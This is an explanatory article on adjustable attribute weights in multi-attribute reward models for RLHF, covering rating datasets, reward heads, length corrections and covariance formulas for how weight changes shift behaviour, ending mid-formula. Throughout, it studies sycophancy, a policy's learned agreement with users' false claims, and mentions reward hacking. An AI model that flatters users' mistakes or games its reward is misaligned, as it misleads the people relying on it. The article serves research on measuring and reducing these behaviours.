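# Adjustable attribute weights in steerable reward models and policies

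## Adjustable attribute weights and the question of isolation

Adjustable attribute weights are numbers that a user can set after training to change how much a language model favours particular qualities in its responses, such as helpfulness, correctness or brevity. They come from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of turning a text predictor into an assistant, has been criticised because it fixes the balance between such qualities once, for every user. Adjustable weights let each user set that balance, for example by giving up some brevity for correctness.

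Someone who raises the weight on correctness presumably wants correctness to rise and everything else to stay the same, a property called isolation. Isolation would be convenient for users. It would also let researchers treat a change in one weight as an experiment on the training signal, which might help to show why a model behaves as it does.

### From human ratings to a policy

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. This makes it a policy, written π(y|x), and training changes its probabilities. For a question about the capital of Australia, a decent policy puts most of its probability on responses that name Canberra and a little on responses that name Sydney.

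RLHF has three main steps, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. In the first, the model learns to imitate example responses. In the second, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and their choices train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score r(x,y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

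P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins about 88% of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding five to every score for a prompt would not change them, and a score of 4.2 is meaningless without another score to compare it with.

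The third step is reward optimisation. It changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable, but with a charge for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before this step:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E is the average over the policy's own responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under π_ref. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. According to *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), developers use the penalty to preserve linguistic competence and to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy produces responses that score well without being good.

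This problem has an exact solution in the ideal case, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take as their starting point. In the notation used here (their β is the inverse of this one) it reads

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

So the best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. If one response scores one point above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1, and about 7.4 when β = 0.5. Real training only approximates this, but the formula implies that a behaviour in the final policy depends on both the reward and the habits the reference policy already had.

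### What a single score hides

If a reward model gives one response 4.2 and another 3.1, we can't tell from the scores whether the first won because it was right, because it was longer, or because it flattered the user. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) criticizes the single-score reward models that lead the standard benchmarks on these grounds, calling their scores opaque and prone to surface bias. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already objected in *SteerLM* that RLHF treats human preference as if it had one dimension. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) noted that a policy trained on a helpfulness reward tends to produce long responses, although many users want help in few words. If two users prefer response B and a third prefers C, a single-score model learns the majority's ranking and loses the third user's preference.

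*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum of these features to the human choices. The sum predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model). Whether a response matched the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the first. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, so crowdworkers asked to judge helpfulness were apparently judging several things at once.

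The same researchers then tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user's mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing response, though on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher in 45% of cases. Much of the 95% therefore seems to have reflected detail and polish, which no one could have known from the first comparison's scores alone.

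### Several scores and a weighted sum

The obvious remedy is to keep the qualities apart. A reward model can return a list of attribute scores,

r(x,y) = (r₁(x,y), …, r_k(x,y)),

with one number for each named quality. Both kinds are in use: *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models from the inside, names Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B as a model with one output and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward as a model with several. Reward optimisation still needs a single number to maximise, so the scores go into a weighted sum,

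w·r = w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k,

in which each w_i is an attribute weight.

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for a plan for a day in the capital. Response A is a warm, detailed plan for Sydney. Response B points out the mistake and sketches a day in Canberra. In this invented example, the scores for helpfulness, correctness and brevity are (4, 1, 3) for A and (2, 4, 3) for B. With weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), A gets 3.0 and B gets 2.7, so training pushes the policy towards A. If only the weights change, to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), A gets 2.4 and B gets 3.1, so training pushes the policy towards B.

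No choice of weights maximises every attribute at once. Adjustable weights are meant to let users choose their own point on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes at which no attribute score can rise without another falling. Maximising a weighted sum of the scores with positive weights gives an outcome on the front, and different weights can give different outcomes.

Giving an attribute 70% of the weight does not produce 70% of the attribute. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *One Model for All* with a toy task in which a simulated fisherman earns separate rewards for catching fish and gathering wood. They trained nine agents on weighted sums of the two rewards, with the weight on wood ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. One of the rewards dominated, and the results did not spread out in proportion to the weights. He and colleagues were presenting a rival method, so the example suits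 their argument. However, the shape of the Pareto front alone can produce this outcome. Where the front is straight or bends inwards, a weighted sum has its maximum at one end, and a small change in the weights either does nothing or flips the result to the other end.

### Four places for a setting

The user with the plan for Sydney wants more correctness. The number to change is in one of four places, depending on the method.

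The adjusted quantity can be an attribute's weight in the reward sum, raised from 0.3 to 0.5, for example. This change affects responses only if someone reruns reward optimisation with the new sum or uses best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses from the existing policy and keeps the one with the highest total.

An adjustable attribute weight can take the form of an attribute label in the prompt, as in SteerLM, where the user writes a target such as "correctness:9" and the response from a model trained on labelled responses is meant to match it. It can also be a preference direction, which is a list of weights scaled to length one, such as ⟨0.8, 0.6⟩. Directional preference alignment, the method of Wang and colleagues, puts this list in the prompt too. In rewarded soups, the weight is a merge coefficient. This method trains one specialist model for each attribute and averages the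 models' parameters in proportions the user chooses.

A value of 0.9 would mean something different as a label, a weight or a merge coefficient. A label specifies a level of an attribute, which can be unattainable; Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that must be both extremely helpful and extremely short. A weight specifies an attribute's importance relative to the others, which the model can always act on. A merge coefficient is a proportion of parameters, and its effect on behaviour has to be found by experiment.

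### The response matrix

What a setting actually does can go into a table. In the response matrix M, the entry in row i and column j is the change in measured behaviour i per unit change in setting j:

M_ij = (change in behaviour i) / (change in setting j).

Here is an example with three attribute weights. All the numbers are invented, and behaviours are measured in points on a scale from 0 to 4.

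| Measured behaviour | Helpfulness weight | Correctness weight | Brevity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Correctness | −0.4 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Brevity | −1.2 | −0.2 | 2.5 |

Each column shows the effects of changing one weight. If the helpfulness weight goes up by 0.1, helpfulness rises by 0.20 points, while correctness drops by 0.04 and brevity by 0.12, which are off-target effects. Under isolation, each weight would move only its own attribute, so every entry off the diagonal would be zero, leaving only 2.0, 1.5 and 2.5.

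The matrix is reliable only near one starting point, since a weight's effect at 0.2 may differ from its effect at 0.8. Some methods also make it impossible to change one weight alone. For example, a preference direction must keep length one, so raising the first entry of ⟨0.8, 0.6⟩ to 0.9 lowers the second to about 0.44, and the measured result combines the effects of both changes.

The rows can also include behaviours that have no weight of their own. A fourth row could record how often the model accepts a user's false claim, and a setting that looks perfectly isolated in the three-row table might have a large entry there. A diagonal matrix therefore shows isolation only for the behaviours measured.

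### Controllability, isolation and attribution

The running example from here on is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users' mistaken claims. Shapira and colleagues measure it as the probability that a response endorses the user's stance, averaged over prompts in which that stance is false. The restriction to false stances is essential because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Someone might suspect that the reward for helpfulness caused the trait. On this account, raters found agreeable responses helpful, the helpfulness score came to reflect that preference, and training on the score made the model sycophantic. Since the model has an adjustable helpfulness weight, the natural test is to lower it and see whether sycophancy falls.

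Three separate questions are now in play, and it is easy to answer one and believe that one has answered another.

Controllability is whether the model follows the setting, which He and colleagues define as systematic variation in behaviour that is consistent with the preferences a user specifies. It concerns the diagonal of the matrix, where helpfulness, for example, should fall when its weight falls.

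Isolation means that changing an attribute's setting changes only that attribute. A model can get much better at making the requested change while hardly improving at isolation, as *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) shows. The study used written requests to rewrite a text, for instance to make it harder to read, rather than adjustable weights. It split each model's error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama 3.1 family cut the median error along the requested direction from 0.667 to 0.455. The sideways movement hardly improved. Even for the newer Llama 3.3 70B, its median size was about 0.72 of the whole movement. In a second experiment, a small model, before any extra training, returned the source text unchanged in 135 of 1,024 cases, so it left the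 other attributes alone but also failed to make the requested change.

No entry in the matrix settles trait attribution, which is the question of whether the change reveals where a trait came from. The suspicion about helpfulness is reasonable. When Shapira and colleagues gave public reward models agreeing and correcting responses to prompts that contained a user's mistake, the agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. But the reward is not the only possible explanation. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of its reinforcement learning, before that stage could have produced any.

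The newest evidence points to additional causes of inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference for validating responses in three sets of human comparisons, often strongest where the user was right. They also trained a small model on rewards from an AI judge whose written instructions either emphasised or suppressed a value such as supportiveness or empathy. Across 20 such values, emphasising a value rather than suppressing it raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 2.95 percentage points. The increase was 5.98 points for supportiveness, where the instructions rewarded validating the user's views. The researchers chose these 20 values as likely to have this effect; among values chosen at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. Across 14 finished models, placing a short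 profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without changing any reward.

If the model accepts fewer false claims after the helpfulness weight goes down, the helpfulness score may have been rewarding agreement. But if the weights must sum to one, the correctness weight also went up, and that alone could have reduced agreement.

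## How attribute scores are produced and why they move together

Attribute scores begin with people rating responses on several qualities. A reward model then learns to predict how those people would rate new responses. When two attributes rise and fall together in the ratings, they tend to do so in the model's scores too, so a user who changes the weight on one may change the reward for both.

### What the raters did

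Nvidia's two HelpSteer datasets come with detailed accounts of how their attribute scores were produced. For the first, described in *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a 43-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each of 10,459 prompts. About 200 contractors in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Correctness covers missing facts as well as errors. Coherence is consistency and clarity, complexity is the expertise a writer would need, and verbosity is the amount of detail. Raters scored each response on its own instead of comparing pairs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained.

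The first dataset had one rater per response. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used at least three, and added two more when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Each rater scored two responses to the same prompt in sequence, so that a much better response would get a much higher score. The researchers kept the three ratings in closest agreement, then dropped prompts where the helpfulness ratings for either response still differed by more than two points. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations and contains 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

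The table gives the final agreement between raters, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a four-point disagreement sixteen times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. Zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. The other columns give each attribute's correlation with helpfulness.

| Attribute | Rater agreement, HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
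|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.791 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.793 | 0.8525 | 0.9430 |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 0.6348 | 0.4979 |
| Complexity | 0.427 | 0.2361 | 0.1805 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 0.2555 | 0.0600 |

The agreement figures partly result from filtering. The last filter used only helpfulness ratings, and it raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791. Agreement on correctness rose almost as much, from 0.715 to 0.793, while agreement on complexity rose only from 0.416 to 0.427. Raters who disagreed about a response's helpfulness had apparently disagreed about its correctness too.

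Helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.943. Given that correlation and the spread of the ratings, the difference between a response's two ratings has a standard deviation of only about 0.43 points on the five-level scale.

The attributes are also correlated. In the first dataset, the other four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the remaining three add only 0.3 percentage points. Coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63 but explains almost no variance beyond what correctness already explains, which is only possible if coherence and correctness correlate at roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

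### Why the ratings rise and fall together

Some of this dependence is real, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. A tourist who followed the warm, detailed plan for Sydney would spend the day in the wrong city. Better annotation can't and shouldn't remove this part of the dependence.

The HelpSteer2 rating guidelines also make helpfulness and correctness scores somewhat dependent on each other. They describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating" and count missing information against correctness, so a response that leaves half the task undone can lose points on both. They also count failure to address a false premise against correctness, so a rater who followed them would mark the Sydney plan down for correctness and probably for helpfulness. A helpfulness score trained on such ratings need not reward agreement with a user's mistakes, even if the crowdworkers in the Anthropic dataset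 often did.

Another possible cause is the halo effect, in which a general impression of something affects every specific judgement about it. The worked examples in the guidelines avoid it. One response, which claims that eczema is a sign of a tainted body and soul and recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance, is wrong but clear, so it gets 0 for correctness and 3 for coherence. In another example, "No" and a full-sentence version of the same answer both get 4 for correctness, but "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and the full sentence gets 3. Raters working through thousands of responses may have separated the attributes less well.

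The size of the halo effect in HelpSteer2 is hard to judge because the same person rated every attribute of a response. If a different person rated each attribute, any remaining correlation could not come from one person's overall impression.

Correctness was a stronger predictor of helpfulness in the newer dataset than in the older one. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because nearly all the newer responses were coherent (the average was 3.64 out of 4), so differences in helpfulness depended mainly on factual accuracy. That seems plausible, and it would explain why coherence became a weaker predictor. But the newer dataset also had more raters and heavier filtering, which would have raised the correlation for correctness because random errors in ratings pull correlations towards zero.

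They read the lower correlation for verbosity as a sign that length influenced the raters less. Longer responses could also explain it, since the average length had tripled from 497 characters to 1,493, and extra detail adds more to a terse answer than to a full one. Either way, these correlations describe a particular set of responses and raters, and they can change when the responses do.

### From ratings to regression heads

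To turn ratings into a reward model, the developers take a language model and replace its final step. The model still converts the prompt and response into a hidden state h(x,y), a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). Each attribute gets a regression head, which is a list of coefficients v_i and a constant b_i, and its score is

r_i(x,y) = v_i · h(x,y) + b_i.

Training adjusts the heads and the underlying model to minimise the squared difference between these scores and the human ratings. HelpSteer2 did this with Llama 3 70B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, the resulting scores have a fixed scale, so a 4 for one prompt is comparable to a 4 for another. A separate verbosity head should also help the model distinguish length from quality.

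All five heads read the same hidden state. Over any set of responses, the covariance of two scores is

Cov(r_i, r_j) = v_iᵀ Σ v_j,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden state. Even heads at right angles to each other can produce correlated scores, if the parts of the hidden state they read tend to vary together.

The shared hidden state contains thousands of numbers, enough to produce five unrelated scores if the ratings were unrelated, so sharing it doesn't necessarily cause the correlation. But the training data contain few responses whose helpfulness and correctness ratings differ much, and some of those differences are noise. A model could therefore fit the ratings well by learning one general direction for a good response and using it in both heads. The two scores might then stay close even on responses where a careful person would rate the two attributes differently.

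### Collapsing the scores into one reward

HelpSteer2's 70-billion-parameter reward model uses fixed weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. The team searched for the weights that performed best on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The weights therefore reflect the preference judgments in RewardBench, the same benchmark on which the team reported its results.

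Verbosity can have a negative weight and still correlate slightly positively with helpfulness, because the weight applies with the other scores held fixed. If two responses are equally helpful, correct, coherent and complex, the wordier one gets a lower reward. An extra point of verbosity lowers the reward by 0.4, which a gain of about 0.6 points in helpfulness would offset.

The penalty helps on some comparisons and hurts on others. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared nine reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style separately from substance. The Nemotron model scored highest of the nine (56.1%) when the better response was concise and the worse one detailed. It scored lowest (81.0%) when the better response was the detailed one, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the style penalty.

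When the HelpSteer2 team trained policies, it dropped complexity and verbosity and used

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

If a user swapped the first two weights, a response's total would typically change by about 0.06 points, judging by the spread of the human ratings. The helpfulness and correctness terms together have a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the ranking of responses would hardly change. When two scores are nearly the same, the data provide little basis for dividing the weight between them. This could also be why the search gave the Nemotron model a helpfulness weight of apparently 0.3 (the paper misprints the number), less than half the 70-billion-parameter model's 0.65, although the other weights were similar.

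Two of the team's training runs show that an attribute's weight can be a poor guide to a policy's behaviour. In the first, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, and chose the preferred response in each pair by its helpfulness rating alone. The policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, rose from 0.6025 to 0.6321, which they attribute to the correlation between helpfulness and correctness. In the second, they ran reinforcement learning on the weighted sum above, in which correctness has the largest weight, and the score fell to 0.5629. They suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of this test, so the drop may reflect the test's format more than correctness in general.

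Fixed weights treat a request for a proof and a request for a bedtime story alike. ArmoRM, which Haoxiang Wang, Wei Xiong and colleagues (2024) presented in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, makes the weights depend on the prompt:

R(x,y) = g₁(x) r′₁(x,y) + … + g_k(x) r′_k(x,y).

A small gating network reads the prompt and produces the weights g_i(x), which are never negative and sum to one. It learns them from ordinary comparisons between responses. The approach needs a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues count 585,400 samples for ArmoRM's attribute scores and about a million for its gating network. The network sets the weights instead of the user, unless a developer adds a way to override it.

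The r′ scores include a correction for length. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score,

r′_i = r_i − λ_i r_verbosity,

and chooses λ_i so that the result has no correlation with verbosity over a reference set of responses. For the ordinary Pearson correlation, the right value is λ_i = Cov(r_i, r_verbosity) / Var(r_verbosity).

The value of λ depends heavily on the reference set, as the HelpSteer figures show. Applied to the human ratings, the formula gives a λ for helpfulness of 0.27 in HelpSteer and 0.10 in HelpSteer2. Using 0.27 on HelpSteer2 would change a correlation of 0.06 to about −0.10, replacing a slight preference for long responses with a slight preference for short ones.

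The subtraction also changes what the helpfulness score means. The new score leaves out whatever verbosity predicts, including detail that people found useful, and raising its weight also raises the penalty on verbosity. The correction does not address the much stronger link between helpfulness and correctness.

### Cleaner scores and their costs

A reward model can have uncorrelated scores if the scores don't have to correspond to named attributes. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, started from about 550,000 comparisons with no attribute ratings. For each, they subtracted the hidden state of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction in which these differences vary most, then the orthogonal direction in which they vary most, and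 so on. Each direction serves as a reward head, and the score differences the heads produce are uncorrelated over the data used to find them. A model whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers yields 2,048 heads.

Luo and colleagues did not determine what each head measures, and they warn that the method gives no control over it. They tested the first 100 heads on comparisons about particular qualities. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, head 9 was the most accurate for both user-friendliness (79.8%) and humour (96.4%), compared with 50.6% and 69.0% for a conventional single head. Picking the best of 100 heads on 80-odd examples inflates these scores, but if every head performed at chance, the best would reach only about 65%, so the heads do contain information about preferences. However, because head 9 is the best available for both qualities, it can't be used to adjust humour alone.

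The method fits a particular user by blending the heads according to how well each predicts a few of that user's choices. With five examples per quality, average accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for the single head. Random heads reached 77.1% or 84.8% under the same procedure, depending on the distribution they came from, so a good part of the gain came from having many heads and a few examples. The named qualities still overlapped even though the components were orthogonal. The blend for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with the blends for humour and linguistic creativity.

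Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, keep the names and edit the reward head of a finished single-score model. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes a hidden state using a small number of active coordinates, and tie one coordinate to each named attribute. For length, they use differences in word count and rewrites that make a response longer or shorter. They then calculate C_a, the covariance between the hidden state and attribute a's coordinate, and subtract some of that direction from the reward head w:

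w′ = w − λ · [(w · C_a) / (C_a · C_a)] · C_a.

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator. With λ = 1, the new head is at right angles to C_a, so the edited reward has zero covariance with the coordinate over the data used to calculate C_a. This is similar to ArmoRM's subtraction, but applied to the head instead of the scores, and it depends on reference data in the same way.

For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out comparisons within a fixed limit. The edits are imprecise. A coordinate's correlation with the measure of its attribute averages 0.55, which is much better than the 0.26 from an ordinary sparse autoencoder but low enough that an edit aimed at length could remove something else.

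Even so, the edits affected trained policies. Liu and colleagues trained two small models with the original and edited versions of a reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the responses. For Qwen3-4B, the sycophancy rating was 0.06 before training, 0.08 after training on the original reward and 0.04 after training on the edited one. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 0.06, 0.11 and 0.03. Unnecessary verbosity was also lower with the edited reward, and quality was about the same or better. The original reward seems to have encouraged some sycophancy. However, the edited version could combine corrections for several attributes, so we can't tell from these runs whether the sycophancy correction caused the lower ratings.

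### The case for correlated heads

These methods treat correlation as undesirable, but Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model can benefit from it. They attach a Bradley–Terry head for overall preference and several regression heads for attributes to the same hidden state and train them together.

Their argument uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data pin down a model's parameters. Let g₀ be the gradient of the overall score, meaning the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that score fastest, and let g_k be the same for attribute k. The ratings for attribute k add information along g₀ in proportion to

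(g₀ · g_k)² / σ_k²,

where σ_k² is the noise in the ratings. If the two directions overlap, learning to predict correctness also sharpens the overall score. If they are at right angles, the attribute's ratings add nothing along g₀. Zhang and colleagues assume a positive relationship, on the reasonable grounds that better responses tend to score higher on most attributes, though because the term is squared a negative overlap would help just as much.

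Their assumption is about how the attributes relate to overall preference, and it doesn't directly cover how they relate to each other. But attribute heads that all track overall preference closely can't be independent. For example, if two attributes each correlate with overall preference at 0.8, they must correlate with each other at 0.28 or more.

With Mistral-7B as the base model, the average of the attribute scores picked the better response on RewardBench 66.0% of the time when the researchers trained on HelpSteer2 ratings alone, and 79.9% of the time when they added a preference head and 40,000 comparisons. Some of that improvement must come from the extra data. In a fairer test on a smaller model, they derived the comparisons from the HelpSteer2 ratings, which required no new judgements. Accuracy rose from 51.3%, barely above chance, to 56.8%.

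Zhang and colleagues also tracked how attribute scores changed as a policy trained on each kind of reward. With a conventional single-score reward, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With the preference head from joint training, all five rose. The jointly trained model's own attribute heads produced these scores, so this was not an independent check. A developer who wants better responses overall would probably welcome the second result, but a user who wanted more correctness at the same length would also have got more verbosity.

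## What theory predicts when one weight changes

If training reached the best possible policy, we could calculate the effect of a small weight change before making it. The change in a behaviour would depend on its covariance with that weight's score, which measures how much the two vary together across the policy's responses to the same prompt. Real training falls short of this ideal, but we can still use the calculation to identify which off-target effects come from the scores themselves and would remain even with perfect training.

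### The covariance formula

With a weighted sum of attribute scores as the reward, the optimal policy from the first section becomes

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(w·r(x,y)/β) / Z_w(x).

Z_w(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(w·r(x,y)/β) over all responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this policy is the best one by rewriting the objective. For any policy q,

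E_q[w·r] − β · KL(q ‖ π_ref) = β log Z_w(x) − β · KL(q ‖ π_w).

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is a penalty that is zero only when q equals π_w, so π_w is the only optimal policy. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, trace this result to work in information theory by Kullback and Khairat (1966) and Csiszár (1975).

Now let t(x,y) be any behaviour that someone can measure in a response, such as its word count, or a 1 if it accepts a user's false claim and a 0 if it doesn't. We want to know how the average of t changes with the weight w_j. Taking logarithms of the optimal policy gives

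log π_w(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + w·r(x,y)/β − log Z_w(x).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on w_j. The derivative of the second is r_j(x,y)/β. The derivative of log Z_w(x) works out as the policy's average of r_j, divided by β. Together,

∂ log π_w(y|x) / ∂w_j = (r_j(x,y) − E_w[r_j]) / β.

So a response gains probability if its score on attribute j is above the average for that prompt, and loses probability if its score is below. To get the effect on t, multiply each response's change in probability by its value of t and add up:

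∂E_w[t] / ∂w_j = Σ_y π_w(y|x) · t(x,y) · (r_j(x,y) − E_w[r_j]) / β = Cov_w(t, r_j) / β.

The covariance is positive when responses with above-average scores on attribute j also tend to have above-average values of t. The subscript w means that the responses come from the current policy. They all answer the same prompt. For a set of prompts, the effect is the average of the per-prompt covariances.

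Statisticians call a set of distributions of this form an exponential family, and the link between derivatives and covariances is a textbook result. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states it for the scores themselves, citing Wainwright and Jordan's *Graphical models, exponential families, and variational inference* (2008). The technique of differentiating log Z comes from statistical mechanics, according to *From Physics to Statistics* (2026). For language models, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) shows that a small step of training on a weighted sum changes each attribute's average score in proportion to that score's covariance with the sum. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for any behaviour, whether or not a score measures it.

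### What isolation would require

If t is itself one of the attribute scores, the formula gives the response matrix:

M_ij = Cov_w(r_i, r_j) / β.

The diagonal entries are variances, which can't be negative, so raising one weight alone never lowers the score for its attribute. The change has no effect on a prompt where every response gets the same score for that attribute. Isolation requires the off-diagonal entries to be zero, which happens only if the scores have no covariance. A weaker KL penalty scales up every entry, including the unwanted ones off the diagonal.

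The matrix must also be symmetric, so raising the helpfulness weight changes the correctness score exactly as much as raising the correctness weight changes the helpfulness score. The invented table in the first section is not symmetric, with entries of 0.5 and −0.4 for that pair. A researcher who measured such a table with small weight changes could conclude that the policies were not optimal, or that the measured behaviours differed from the scores used in training.

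A trait with no score of its own follows the same formula. Let p be the probability that a response accepts the user's false claim. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance simplifies, and

∂p / ∂w_j = p(1 − p) · (average r_j of accepting responses − average r_j of correcting responses) / β.

Suppose that half of a policy's responses accept that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and that these responses score half a point higher on helpfulness, on average, than the ones that correct the mistake. With β = 1, raising the helpfulness weight by 0.1 adds about 1.25 percentage points to the acceptance rate. If only 5% of responses accept the mistake, the same half-point gap adds about 0.24 points. Shapira and colleagues likewise conclude that training as a whole has little sycophancy to amplify when a policy is confident of the answer whatever the user believes.

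They also tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. They divided prompts containing a user's mistake into those where agreeing responses had the higher average reward and those where correcting responses did. As N increased in best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose on the first group and fell on the second, even though they had measured the gaps on responses from a different model. The test used the whole reward, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't show the effect of changing any single attribute weight.

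### Raising one score alone

If two scores move together, a user can try to cancel the side effect by changing both weights. This is a compensated change, and for small moves the response matrix says how to make it. Write C for the covariance matrix of the scores. A weight change Δw moves the average scores by CΔw/β, so the weight change that produces a desired move Δμ is

Δw = β · C⁻¹ · Δμ.

When scores have a Gaussian distribution, changing a weight shifts their averages but not their covariances, so the formula is exact for changes of any size. For two such scores with a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.85 and β = 1, raising the first weight by 0.1 raises the first average score by 0.1 and the second by 0.085. Raising the first average score by 0.1 without changing the second requires raising the first weight by 0.360 and lowering the second weight by 0.306.

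The ratio of these two changes is 0.85. In effect, the user is raising the weight on r₁ − 0.85r₂, the part of the first score that the second doesn't predict. ArmoRM uses the same subtraction to remove verbosity. The difference r₁ − 0.85r₂ has a variance of only 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775, so moving it by the same amount takes a much larger weight.

The larger weights also push the policy further from where it started. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives an exact expression for the divergence between two policies of this form. For small changes it reduces to

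KL ≈ Δwᵀ C Δw / (2β²),

which is again exact in the Gaussian example. The simple change costs 0.005 and the compensated change costs about 0.018, or 3.6 times as much. In general the factor is 1/(1 − ρ²) for a correlation of ρ. The table compares three correlations, two of them close to figures from the HelpSteer datasets (0.943 for helpfulness and correctness, 0.06 for helpfulness and verbosity).

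| Correlation | Side effect of the simple change | Change in first weight | Change in second weight | KL cost relative to the simple change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | +0.006 | +0.100 | −0.006 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | +0.085 | +0.360 | −0.306 | 3.6 |
| 0.943 | +0.094 | +0.903 | −0.851 | 9.0 |

With more than two scores, ρ² becomes the share of the first score's variance that the other scores jointly explain. For helpfulness in the first HelpSteer dataset, that share was 73.0%, which would give a factor of 3.7.

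Dymetman proves that, among all policies with a given set of average scores, the policy of the form π_w has the smallest divergence from the starting policy. So no training method can raise the first score by 0.1 and keep the second constant with less divergence than this policy has.

Compensation also protects only the scores it includes. Suppose acceptance of false claims has a covariance of 0.10 with the first score, helpfulness, and −0.05 with the second, correctness. Raising the helpfulness weight by 0.1 increases acceptance by about one percentage point. The compensated change increases it by about 0.360 × 0.10 + 0.306 × 0.05 = 0.051, or five points. Both weight changes increase acceptance, because the larger helpfulness weight rewards agreeing with false claims more and the smaller correctness weight penalizes it less.

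The obvious response is to include the trait in the calculation. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction, in KL terms, that stops reward optimisation from increasing sycophancy on a prompt. It subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with the user's mistake. In the notation used here the penalty is

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀),

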